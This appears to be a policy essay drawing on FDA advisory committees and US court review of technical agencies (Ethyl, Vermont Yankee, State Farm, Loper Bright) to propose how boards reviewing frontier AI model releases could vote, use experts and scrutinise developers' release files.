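The FDA looks more cautious than its advisers after a year but more permissive in the longer run, because companies submitted more evidence and the agency approved a third of the drugs that committees had opposed. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, so a vote against a drug often delayed approval rather than preventing it. The FDA usually approved these drugs without consulting the committee again, so the advisers could not judge whether the new evidence answered their objections.

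An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found the same short-term caution in meetings from 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, the FDA departed from 22% of the recommendations, and three-quarters of those departures were more restrictive than the advice. A likely reason, given in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*, is that the FDA can ask a company for another study and wait for the results, while a committee has to vote on the evidence it has. The exception was safety measures for drugs already on sale, where the FDA departed from 48% of the votes, mostly by declining to act when its advisers wanted it to.

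High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not show that the committees had much influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that committees may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or have members chosen to give a particular answer. The FDA also decides when to consult them. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the agency followed the committees' votes as often as before.

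Public advice can have an effect even when the agency rejects it. The FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. Because the vote was public, the decision damaged the agency's reputation. OpenAI's chief executive could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without such damage, because that advice is not published.

### Temporary experts and consumer representatives

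The FDA brings temporary members onto its advisory committees for their knowledge of the subject, rather than keeping every kind of expert on permanently. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that temporary members made up half the voters at 88 meetings. The FDA's action matched the temporary members' majority in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' majority in 80.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

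Temporary members would suit AI boards, which need a virologist for one release and a network specialist for the next. Anthropic's trustees can already ask for outside reviewers, but temporary members would also join the discussion and vote. However, whoever picks them can tilt the result. When the temporary members' majority differed from the FDA's eventual action, it favoured putting or keeping the drug on the market in 9 of 11 cases. The permanent members' majority did so in 10 of the 17 cases where it differed from the FDA. These figures don't show that anyone chose the temporary members for their views, but a company that selected half of a board before each release would invite that suspicion.

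None of these studies measured how consumer and patient representatives affected the result of a vote, but there is some evidence that they affect the discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, used software to measure how widely the members' words ranged in meaning. Meetings with a larger share of consumer representatives had broader discussions, though the result was only weakly significant. A wider mix of professions was also associated with broader discussion, and that effect was clearer. A broader discussion makes it less likely that everybody overlooks the same problem, though it is not necessarily a better discussion.

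### Voting at the same time

That study was mainly about a change in how FDA committees voted. Until August 2007, members announced their votes and reasons one after another, so later voters knew what earlier ones had decided. Since then, all members have voted at the same time by pressing a button and explained their votes afterwards.

About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% afterwards. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members, the study's estimate of the fall was smaller but still substantial, from 44.5% to 32.1%. Some of the fall may have happened because members could no longer copy each other's votes, but more than half of it was associated with more varied discussion before the vote. Members put more questions to named colleagues, and the quieter ones spoke more. Members who can't see a specialist's vote before casting their own have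 a reason to ask during the discussion what the specialist thinks.

The recommendations may also have improved, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that members talked differently. Under the old system, 6 of the 70 drugs that a committee supported and the FDA approved later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. The committees supported a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so greater strictness does not explain the difference. But the numbers are small, and the later drugs had had less time for problems to appear. Every committee also switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and other changes around 2007 could explain part of the difference.

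### How often AI safety experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives an idea of how reliable expert judgement is in AI safety. The study examined whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from weaker ones. For comparison, 10 safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

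Baig and colleagues estimated that experts would choose the same proposal as the study's labels 77% of the time in the clearest cases. These were the 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They checked these preferences against scores from researchers who had not been part of that discussion. A more common measure, which compares only people who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs.

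Before any discussion or filtering, the experts agreed only 53% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the text, which discussion can correct. More time might not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

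The 77% also measures agreement, not accuracy. If most safety researchers shared a mistaken view of which work matters, they would agree with each other and still be wrong. Choosing between research proposals is different from judging whether a model is safe, but both require people to predict how AI systems will behave when there is no answer to look up. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, so on this evidence a board short of experts could not replace the missing experts with a model.

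### Five opinions or one

Suppose a board of five decides a yes-or-no technical question by majority vote, such as whether a filter is strong enough. Assume that each member has a 77% chance of choosing the correct answer and that members make mistakes independently of one another.

The board is right if at least three of its five members are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.77³ × 0.23², or 24.2%. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.77⁴ × 0.23, or 40.4%, and for all five it is 0.77⁵, or 27.1%. The total is about 92%. If four members follow the fifth, the board is right only when that person is, which is 77% of the time, even though the minutes show a unanimous vote.

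Members of real boards share some of their mistakes because they read the same documents. Suppose the staff's report misleads all five members in one case out of ten, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. If each member is still right 77% of the time overall, the majority is right about 88% of the time. Adding members could never raise this above 90%, but giving one member access to the original test records might.

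| Board | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One expert | 77% |
| Five experts who judge independently | 92% |
| Five experts, all misled by the same report in one case out of ten | 88% |
| Five members, four of whom follow the fifth | 77% |
| Two independent experts and three members who guess | 70% |

The last row shows a risk for boards with few specialists in the subject, such as OpenAI's committee of directors. If the lay members guess when they vote on a technical question, the board does worse than a single expert would. Following one of the experts is better than guessing, but it ignores the other's opinion. The lay members would do better to ask the two experts for separate answers, and for more evidence if the answers differ. On the same assumptions, the experts agree about 65% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 92% of the time.

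This argument assumes that experts do better than chance. If each member were right 53% of the time, a majority vote of five independent members would be right only 56% of the time. Voting helps most when members can already answer the question fairly well. The argument also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it gives no reason to let experts outvote lay members on how much risk is acceptable.

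### What carries over to AI boards

Ethics boards have worked with much the same conditions for more than 30 years, and the larger ones regularly review similar studies. Members can compare a new proposal with many earlier ones, and staff can turn routine questions into checklists. AI reviewers have neither advantage. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, and Anthropic has replaced many of its fixed tests with written arguments. A reviewer deciding whether a filter is strong enough for such a model has almost no earlier decisions to consult.

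AI boards also get less feedback than drug committees. When a committee recommends an unsafe drug, patients fall ill, doctors report it and the FDA can add a warning or remove the drug. With AI, it may be impossible to tell which model a criminal used, and a model that causes no disaster in its first year may be safe or may have avoided one by chance. There are only a few major releases a year, so collecting enough cases to repeat the study of FDA votes would take a very long time. Companies could make such a study possible by keeping full transcripts of board meetings and releasing them after a few years.

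The evidence about consent forms is harder to apply. Lay members of ethics boards do well when they have a document written for people like them, but a release file has no equivalent because the people a dangerous model might harm don't sign a consent form. Without a clear task, lay members may spend their time on whatever is easiest to read, such as the public summary. Asking them whether the benefits justify the remaining risk would be more useful, since ethics boards left that comparison out of half their reviews. The chair could ask this separately, after the experts have given their estimates, and record each member's answer.

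Simultaneous voting should transfer more easily to AI review boards, because it does not depend on stable criteria or a large number of cases. It takes almost no effort, and it may encourage members to question the experts before they vote. In OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a vote would not bind the chair, but it would give the directors a record of how many members disagreed.

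## Courts that review technical agencies

Judges who review decisions about air pollution or reactor safety are usually not experts in the science, just as most directors and trustees who review AI releases are not experts in biology or hacking. American judges have argued for about fifty years over how to review technical decisions by agencies. They publish their reasons and disagreements, so court opinions contain better-developed arguments for and against deferring to experts than anything AI companies have written.

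### Lead in petrol

The best-known exchange comes from *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to agencies. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued.

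Both sides accepted that lead is poisonous in large doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food, some small children eat old paint, and nobody can tell from a blood sample where the lead came from. No single study established how much harm leaded petrol did. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the court remarked that somebody could find support in it for almost any conclusion.

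Two of the three judges who first heard the case struck the rules down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they held that the EPA had to show that car emissions add a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard to much of the population. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four.

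Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, applied the "arbitrary and capricious" test from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under this test, judges presume that the agency's decision is valid and uphold it if it has a rational basis, even if they would have decided otherwise. Wright added that judges must still study the evidence to understand what the agency relied on and what it set aside, and that more technical cases require closer study. They then decide only whether the agency's decision was rational.

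To see what was wrong with one of the companies' objections, a judge had to read the study it concerned but did not need to know chemistry. Researchers had kept volunteer prisoners in a chamber with about twice as much lead in the air as the most polluted cities, and in 18 weeks the lead in their blood almost doubled. The companies objected that the level was still below the EPA's warning level. Wright replied that the EPA was worried about a lifetime of exposure, and that the companies were in effect complaining that the researchers had stopped before they poisoned anyone.

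### Bazelon's argument for procedure

Chief Judge Bazelon voted with Wright but wrote separately, because he thought judges should concentrate on how an agency reaches its decision and mostly leave the science alone. His argument has four premises:

1. Judges are "technically illiterate", so their review of scientific and mathematical evidence is "dangerously unreliable".
2. A judge who weighs such evidence anyway will produce something plausible but simplistic, and judges with opposing views will weigh the same data differently.
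3. Good procedure brings out the underlying facts, so it often prevents mistakes before a case reaches a court.
4. If an agency has to set out its reasoning openly, scientists and the public can find faults that a judge would miss.

He concluded that in highly technical cases courts do more good by strengthening an agency's procedures than by examining its evidence. He did not rule out striking down an irrational scientific decision, but he thought judges should be slower to do so the less they understood the science.

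Bazelon was also strict about records. The EPA had not shown clearly when it received each piece of evidence or when the public could comment on it, so the court had to work this out itself. He wrote that he would normally have sent the case back for that reason. He did not, partly because the court itself had ordered the agency to finish within 30 days.

### Leventhal's reply

Judge Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the rules, thought that Bazelon was telling judges to give up:

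1. Congress gives agencies broad powers, and courts have accepted this because judges can check that an agency stays within the law and acts rationally.
2. A judge cannot tell whether a decision is rational without understanding what it is about.
3. Judges can learn enough. They already decide patent cases and make fresh decisions on questions of economics and science, and reviewing an agency's reasoning is less demanding than that.
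4. If the work became too hard, Congress could create specialist courts, but so far it has chosen to rely on generalists.

Judge Harold Leventhal argued that judges must learn enough to test an agency's reasoning but leave the technical decision to the agency. He summarized this as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He thought no review at all would be better than review in which judges approve a decision without examining its substance.

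Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed less than it seems. Both thought the first panel was wrong to substitute its own view of the science for the EPA's. They differed over what a judge should do after someone raises a technical objection. Bazelon would mainly make sure the agency had heard the objection and answered it in public, while Leventhal would also check that the answer made sense.

The case supports both Bazelon and Leventhal. Judges read the same studies and split two to one against the rules, then five to four in favour, much as Bazelon would have predicted. Part of the second split was over procedure. The EPA had published its final report on the health evidence on the same day as the rules, so nobody could comment on it. But Wright's answer on the prisoners shows that a lay judge can recognise a bad technical argument. Leventhal was right on the principle, because a reviewer has to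 examine the answer to an objection to tell whether it is good or evasive. Wright didn't have to find the weak points in the chamber study himself, though, because the companies' lawyers and scientists had looked for them and the EPA had replied, which supports Bazelon's view of where objections come from.

### Courts may not invent procedures

Two years later the Supreme Court ruled out much of Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule for how to count the environmental effects of nuclear waste when it licensed reactors. Before the hearing, it published its staff's study and the background documents. Environmental groups could testify, but could not cross-examine witnesses or demand documents. The D.C. Circuit overturned the rule because it considered these procedures inadequate, although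 the Commission had done everything the law required.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. If judges could demand whatever procedure seemed best, agencies could never predict what would be enough, and would protect themselves by holding something like a trial for every rule. Judges would also be choosing with hindsight, since an agency has to plan a hearing before it knows what will come up. More procedure also does not automatically produce a better record. Courts may still check that an agency followed the steps the law requires, but they may add steps only in extremely rare cases, if ever.

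The same decision also covered a dispute over two reactors in Michigan. An advisory committee of reactor experts had reported that the plant could be safe if the builders resolved "other problems", which the committee had described in earlier reports. The D.C. Circuit said the Commission should have sent the report back for an explanation that a lay person could understand. The Supreme Court called this an unjustified intrusion. The committee's main job was to give technical advice, the earlier reports were public, and no member of the public had asked for a clearer version.

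A release board has no reason to copy this restraint. The Supreme Court was protecting an arrangement in which Congress sets the minimum procedure and agencies decide the rest. No such arrangement stops OpenAI's committee of directors from demanding another round of testing, or a version of the biology report that a retired general can follow. If the report is meant to inform the board, its members need to be able to understand it.

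### The agency must explain its choice

The Supreme Court came closer to Leventhal's position in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, a rule it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The department's car safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cancelled the rule in 1981. By then, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency no longer believed the safety benefits would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

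Insurance companies sued and won. The Court would not substitute its own judgement for the agency's, but it required the agency to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be attributed to a difference of opinion.

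All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to justify not requiring airbags. The agency still considered airbags effective, so requiring them was the obvious answer if detachable belts were the problem, but its explanation never discussed that option. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons in court, but the justices refused to consider them because an agency has to defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

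The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. The agency had argued that it was too uncertain whether the belts would increase use. The majority accepted that real uncertainty can justify cancelling a rule, but said that an agency must explain the evidence it has and, usually, why it is acting before looking for more. In surveys, belt use was more than twice as high among drivers with automatic belts as among drivers with ordinary ones. The agency doubted that this would hold for all drivers, and the majority left that technical question to the agency. But the majority faulted the agency for not considering that an automatic belt stays in use until the driver detaches it, so drivers who did nothing would stay belted. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the minority that the agency's explanation was adequate, because the surveyed drivers had chosen cars with these belts and the cars would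 not start unless the belts were on.

Pierce (2026) sums up the agency's faults as failing to consider an alternative and relying on a finding inconsistent with the evidence. A careful lay person could spot either fault. But checking for these faults requires written reasons, and federal officials published none that would let anyone check their decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Predictions at the frontier of science

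Eighteen days before the seatbelt decision, the Supreme Court had reviewed the nuclear waste rule again, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The rule told licensing boards to assume that no long-lived waste would escape once a storage site was sealed. No such site existed, and the regulator admitted that the assumption was uncertain. The D.C. Circuit had objected that the rule prevented this uncertainty from ever counting against a particular reactor.

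All eight justices who took part upheld the rule. They wrote that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". This standard is very favourable to a company that wants to release a frontier model, because nearly everything in its risk assessment is a prediction of this kind.

But the justices gave other reasons for deferring. The assumption had a limited purpose and was not used to choose a storage site or method. It was one figure in a table that otherwise rested on pessimistic assumptions, such as that all the radioactive gases would escape before the site was sealed. The regulator had also been open about the forecast's weaknesses. It had named the main ways the site could fail, such as water getting in after an earthquake fault or a meteor strike, and its staff had modelled what contaminated water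 would do.

*Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law review article, argues against giving such findings special deference, because deciding how much proof is enough mixes technical judgement with ethical choice. The finding of "no significant release" was partly a forecast about salt and water, and partly a decision that the remaining doubt was too small to matter. An agency's knowledge of geology is a reason to defer to its forecast, but not to its view of how much doubt the public should accept.

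### The meaning of a rule

For four decades, courts also deferred to agencies on some questions of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers, arguing that Congress had not authorised it. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its legal powers, and may not defer just because the law is unclear.

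The official summary of the decision, which appears in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, notes that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must therefore first decide what the law allows, without deference, and only then ask whether the agency used that power reasonably.

In the lead case, Wright gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" means "presents a significant risk of harm". A court would now have to interpret those words independently, though Wright also thought the EPA's reading was correct.

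A release board can likewise separate the question of what a model can do from the question of what the company's framework means. Both questions came up in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The managers who want to release a model may know far more than the board about what it can do, but that gives their reading of the framework no extra weight.

### How deep a review has to go

The most recent of these cases concerns an 88-mile railway in Utah, meant to carry crude oil towards refineries elsewhere. In an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages, the federal board that approves railways acknowledged that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not analyse those effects in detail. The D.C. Circuit held that it should have. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme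 Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that the lower court had not given the board the "substantial judicial deference" it was due, and that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway.

Under the standard set out in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Glicksman 2025), judges decide what the law means by a "detailed" environmental impact statement, but how much detail a particular statement needs depends mainly on facts and on the agency's discretion. Courts should accept the agency's choices if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". A defect in the statement may not be enough reason to overturn a project's approval.

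Scholars disagree about whether broad deference to agencies is an improvement. Schiff and Yates welcome it in their paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* because they think some lower courts had used a purely procedural duty to obstruct major projects. Glicksman objects that Congress passed the environmental law because it did not trust agencies whose main purpose was development. Such agencies can fall under the influence of the industries they oversee, and broad deference protects the agencies that do as well as the conscientious ones. He also expects agencies to divide large projects into small ones so that none seems to need a full environmental statement. An AI developer could similarly avoid a full review by releasing a series of small model updates.

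Glicksman's objection applies with more force to AI companies, because a company that reviews its own release stands to make money from it, whereas a railway regulator might come to sympathise with railways.

### Three standards and one release file

Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, courts review whether an agency's decision was reasonable. A court applying this test to the invented release file would find more problems than a completeness check would, but fewer than a fresh assessment would.

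| Possible defect | Completeness check | Reasonableness review | Fresh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public report is missing | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The version numbers differ, with no explanation | Finds the difference | Also finds that the explanation is missing | Tests whether the changes matter |
| The memo ignores the four filter failures | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
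| Nobody considered releasing the model to fewer people | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The testers gave the model poor tools, so the score of 31 is too low | Misses it | Finds it only if the log or a critic mentions the tools | Finds it |
| The filter fails against a method the testers never tried | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only if new testers try that method |

A reasonableness review of the memo could start with the failure rate. Four failures in 200 hours is one every 50 hours, so an attacker as skilled as the testers might expect to get through after little more than a week of full-time work. The head of safety may have a good answer, for instance that the company would suspend the attacker's account within a day. The reviewer can check whether that answer is in the memo without knowing how a filter works. Under the rule in the seatbelt case, it has to be there when the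 company decides, so an explanation devised after an accident would not count.

A smaller release is an option comparable to the airbags. If the company's own evidence shows that the filter is the weak point, a memo that covers only a full release and no release omits the obvious alternative.

Bazelon's approach does not match any column in the table. It requires more than a completeness check, because a company could complete every step of a bad procedure. He would want outside specialists to see the test plan and results, object to them, and get a written reply. One of them would probably notice the poor tools. A lay reviewer could then see that the company had no answer, and so learn of a technical fault that careful reading would not have revealed.

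A court would not give the word "low" the same deference as the nuclear waste forecast. The memo doesn't list the ways the filter could fail or estimate what would happen if it did, and no cautious assumption elsewhere offsets its optimism about the filter. The word "low" also has a much larger purpose than the waste assumption, since the company is relying on it to release the model.

### Who wrote the file

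Courts can defer to agencies partly because others scrutinise an agency's evidence before a case reaches court. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead. Over the next three years it published three reports on the health evidence, held hearings in Washington, Dallas and Los Angeles, and invited comments on two versions of the rules. The companies submitted rival studies. Other government departments criticised the agency's science, and the dissenting judges later used that criticism against the agency. People with strong reasons to find mistakes had therefore been looking for them for years before Wright reviewed the record.

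A release board, such as OpenAI's committee of directors, usually sees a file that the company's own staff wrote, and hears from nobody whose job is to oppose the release. No rival or member of the public can add to the file, and in most cases no judge will read it.

Expertise is also only one reason to defer to an agency. Congress has given the agency the decision, elected politicians can hold its officials to account, opponents have tested its evidence, and it doesn't profit from the outcome. A developer can usually offer only expertise. The law lets directors rely on experts, but that rule protects directors from lawsuits and isn't evidence that the experts are right. A board therefore has less reason than a court to presume that the decision it reviews is sound.

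This contrast can be overdrawn, because regulators also depend on what companies give them. The file on a nuclear plant starts with a safety report by the utility that wants to build it. But in the licensing system that the Supreme Court described in 1978, the Commission's staff and the committee of reactor experts each evaluated that report, and a licensing board held a public hearing, before any court reviewed the case. Evidence from an interested party can deserve deference once independent experts have examined it. METR's reviews provide some of this independent examination for Anthropic's Risk Reports, though usually after the decision.

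### When only the developer knows enough

A developer could object that this is impossible because only its staff have spent months with the model, seen how it behaved in training and built the tests. Outside critics would be guessing, and a board that relied on their guesses, or its own, would make more mistakes than one that trusted the staff. The developer could add that a process like the EPA's would take far too long. The agency needed nearly three years to issue its rules and more than two to defend them in court.

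The reply is right about some findings. If staff report that a model behaves differently when it can read a long record of its own work, a director has no sensible basis for disagreeing. In the seatbelt decision, the justices treated the surveys of drivers this way. But they still expected the agency to explain what followed from its view, and a developer's knowledge of its model doesn't excuse the developer from doing the same.

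A developer can also know its model best and still judge it unfairly. METR could point out the one-sided follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had shared the details. Much of a developer's knowledge advantage comes from controlling access, so the developer can reduce that advantage whenever it chooses. If a company says outsiders can't assess a claim but has declined to show anyone the evidence, the board should treat the claim as untested.

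The objection about time is harder to answer, since delay has real drawbacks and three years of hearings would be absurd for a model that will be out of date in six months. But a board can get much of the benefit in far less time. It could give one outside specialist two weeks with the file and the model, ask for the best case against release, and require the company to reply in writing. The board would then have both sides of the argument, much as Wright did in the lead case, and lay people can judge a two-sided argument much better than a one-sided report.
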